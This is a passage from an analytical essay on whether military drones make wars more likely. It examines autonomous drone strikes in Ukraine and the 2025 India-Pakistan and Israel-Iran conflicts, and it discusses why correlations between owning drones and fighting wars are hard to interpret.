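Even if the investigators are right in every detail, it is debatable whether the drone was an autonomous weapon. It meets the Pentagon's definition if the target was the propane tank, but not if the target was the gas station, because then a person chose the target and the drone only chose where to hit it. The distinction matters less for the chance of war than for law and blame, because in either case the operator can no longer call off the attack.

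Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that this would be the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians. Autonomous drones may have killed earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Russia's earlier V2U munition also lacked the parts an operator would need to control it, and it flew in groups that recognised each other by painted markings, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country had tested drones that select targets independently in Crimea. CSIS also describes a Ukrainian drone called the Hornet, which uses AI to identify targets and tell them from decoys. It has a range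 of 150 kilometres and costs about $6,000.

Replacing drone pilots with software could save many lives in Ukraine, where pilots are among the enemy's main targets, unlike pilots on American bases far from the fighting. If autonomy spreads, armies could also keep fewer people at the front than remotely piloted drones have allowed. But the people killed in Zaporizhzhia were at a gas station, and Russia has also aimed such drones at fuel pumps and recruitment offices. Autonomy would take the attacker's soldiers out of danger, and Gartzke's warning that machine warfare spreads to civilians would still apply.

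### India and Pakistan

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed militants it said Pakistan supported, and Pakistan denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir, mostly with missiles and guided bombs from crewed aircraft that stayed on the Indian side. Pakistan shot down some of the jets, and India later admitted losing jets but didn't say how many.

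Over the next three nights, India and Pakistan sent large numbers of drones across the border. India said Pakistan launched 300 to 400 in one night. On 10 May the two countries attacked each other's air bases with missiles and then agreed to a ceasefire. The two governments acknowledged fewer than a hundred deaths in total, most of them civilians, though each claimed to have killed many more on the other side.

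Drones seem to have had little to do with India's decision to attack Pakistan in 2025. India had sent soldiers across the Line of Control in 2016 and jets in 2019 after earlier militant attacks, so its response continued a pattern of growing retaliation. The government also faced strong public anger. Drones may have mattered after the first strikes, because they let both sides keep attacking for three days without sending pilots over defended territory.

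It is hard to say whether that was good or bad for peace. Drone attacks may have let each government show that it was responding while avoiding something worse, but they also drew retaliation. By India's account, it attacked an air-defence radar at Lahore because Pakistan had tried to hit Indian military sites with drones and missiles the night before. This response was less restrained than the one American officers gave to losing a single drone, and is consistent with the CNAS finding that Indians were readier than Americans to retaliate.

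A captured pilot can also help end a crisis in a way that a captured drone can't. In 2019 Pakistan captured an Indian pilot and released him two days later, which gave both governments a respectable way to stop fighting.

### Israel and Iran

The war that Israel began on 13 June 2025 is more closely tied to drones, because they helped make its first strike effective. About 200 crewed aircraft attacked nuclear sites, air defences and the homes of senior commanders, while drones smuggled into Iran struck air defences and missile launchers. Iran responded with roughly 550 ballistic missiles and about 1,000 drones. Israel and its partners shot down almost all the drones. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June with bombers and submarine-launched missiles, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

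Israel's war with Iran comes closest to the kind people fear, in which a government attacks another state and loses hardly any soldiers. Iran's government counted more than 1,000 dead. In Israel about 30 people died, nearly all of them civilians, and Israel reported losing no crewed aircraft, although Iran shot down several Israeli drones. But most of Israel's safety came from control of the air and from missile defence. Drones helped to win that control by attacking air defences, and they later flew over Iran to hunt for launchers, which spared pilots some of the most dangerous work.

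Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented the attack as preventive, saying that Iran could soon build nuclear weapons and that Israel had to act first. The military balance also favoured Israel at the time, because it had destroyed much of Iran's air defence in 2024 and badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah in Lebanon. In Powell's terms, Israel had a high chance of success in June 2025 and expected a much lower one later. The drones raised its chance of success in June and reduced its expected losses. Israel had threatened to attack Iran's nuclear programme for well over a decade, so the drones may have made an attack it already wanted look feasible. No one outside the Israeli government knows how much the smuggled drones influenced the decision.

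The ceasefire didn't settle the dispute. In 2026 the United States went to war with Iran in Operation Epic Fury. CSIS groups it with American wars that killed fewer Americans than the 1991 Gulf War, in which 383 died. The low death toll fits the fear that leaders will choose war more readily when few of their own people will die. But American air campaigns against weaker opponents have long had few American deaths, and most of those campaigns came before armed drones. Iran couldn't match American aircraft, but it fired at American bases in the region, so people on the stronger side were still at risk.

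### What the cases can't settle

Four cases are too few to separate the effect of drones from that of the other differences between the rivalries. The table shows what part drones appear to have played in each decision to fight.

| War | Who attacked first, and when | Likely part of drones in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nagorno-Karabakh | Azerbaijan, September 2020 | Raised confidence, perhaps affected the timing |
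| Ukraine | Russia, February 2022 | Little or none |
| India and Pakistan | India, May 2025, after a militant attack | Little; more important once fighting began |
| Israel and Iran | Israel, June 2025 | Made a surprise attack more effective |

The table also includes only wars that happened, so it misses any that drones prevented by persuading a government that an attack would fail. Nobody can count those cases, but Ukraine's drones may already be having that effect on countries watching the war.

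Statistics on many countries could help show whether drones make war more likely, but states that expect trouble are also more likely to buy drones. Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz found in 2017 that countries with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek them. Drones and war would therefore be correlated even if drones had no effect on the likelihood of war.

Suppose 100 countries have a serious rival and 100 don't. Sixty of the countries with rivals buy drones, and ten of the others do. Over ten years, a country with a rival has a 20 percent chance of fighting another state, and a country without one has a 2 percent chance, whether or not it has drones. About 12 of the 70 drone owners (17 percent) will fight, compared with about 10 of the 130 countries without drones (8 percent). Drone owners fight more than twice as often in this example, even though drones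 have no effect on the chance of war.

Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing each country with itself before and after it got drones. Joshua Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz made this comparison, among others, in a 2022 study and found that armed drone programmes were associated with less terrorism between 2001 and 2019. Neither study tested whether owning drones makes a state more likely to start a dispute with another state. The effect on terrorism is a poor guide to the effect on such disputes, because terrorists can't bargain or deter as states do.

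Comparing a country before and after it buys drones is also misleading if it bought them because it was planning a war. Azerbaijan acquired its TB2s and attacked within the same year. The comparison would attribute the whole change to the drones, including whatever part came from the July clashes and Turkey's support. A better test would use changes in access unrelated to the buyer's plans, such as when China began selling armed drones in the 2010s to countries that the United States had refused. That test is still imperfect, because exporters also choose their customers, and a country at odds with its neighbours may look hardest for a willing seller.

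No two states with mostly uncrewed forces have yet fought a war. The war in Ukraine comes closest, and both armies there still depend on hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Azerbaijan and Russia chose ground wars in which they had to expect deaths among their own troops. India and Israel could expect to lose few people at first, but mainly because their pilots attacked from a distance or in skies they controlled. Both were also confronting an enemy they had fought or threatened for years. The popular fear is that a government will fight an equal over something minor because machines would bear nearly all the losses, and none of these governments faced that choice.
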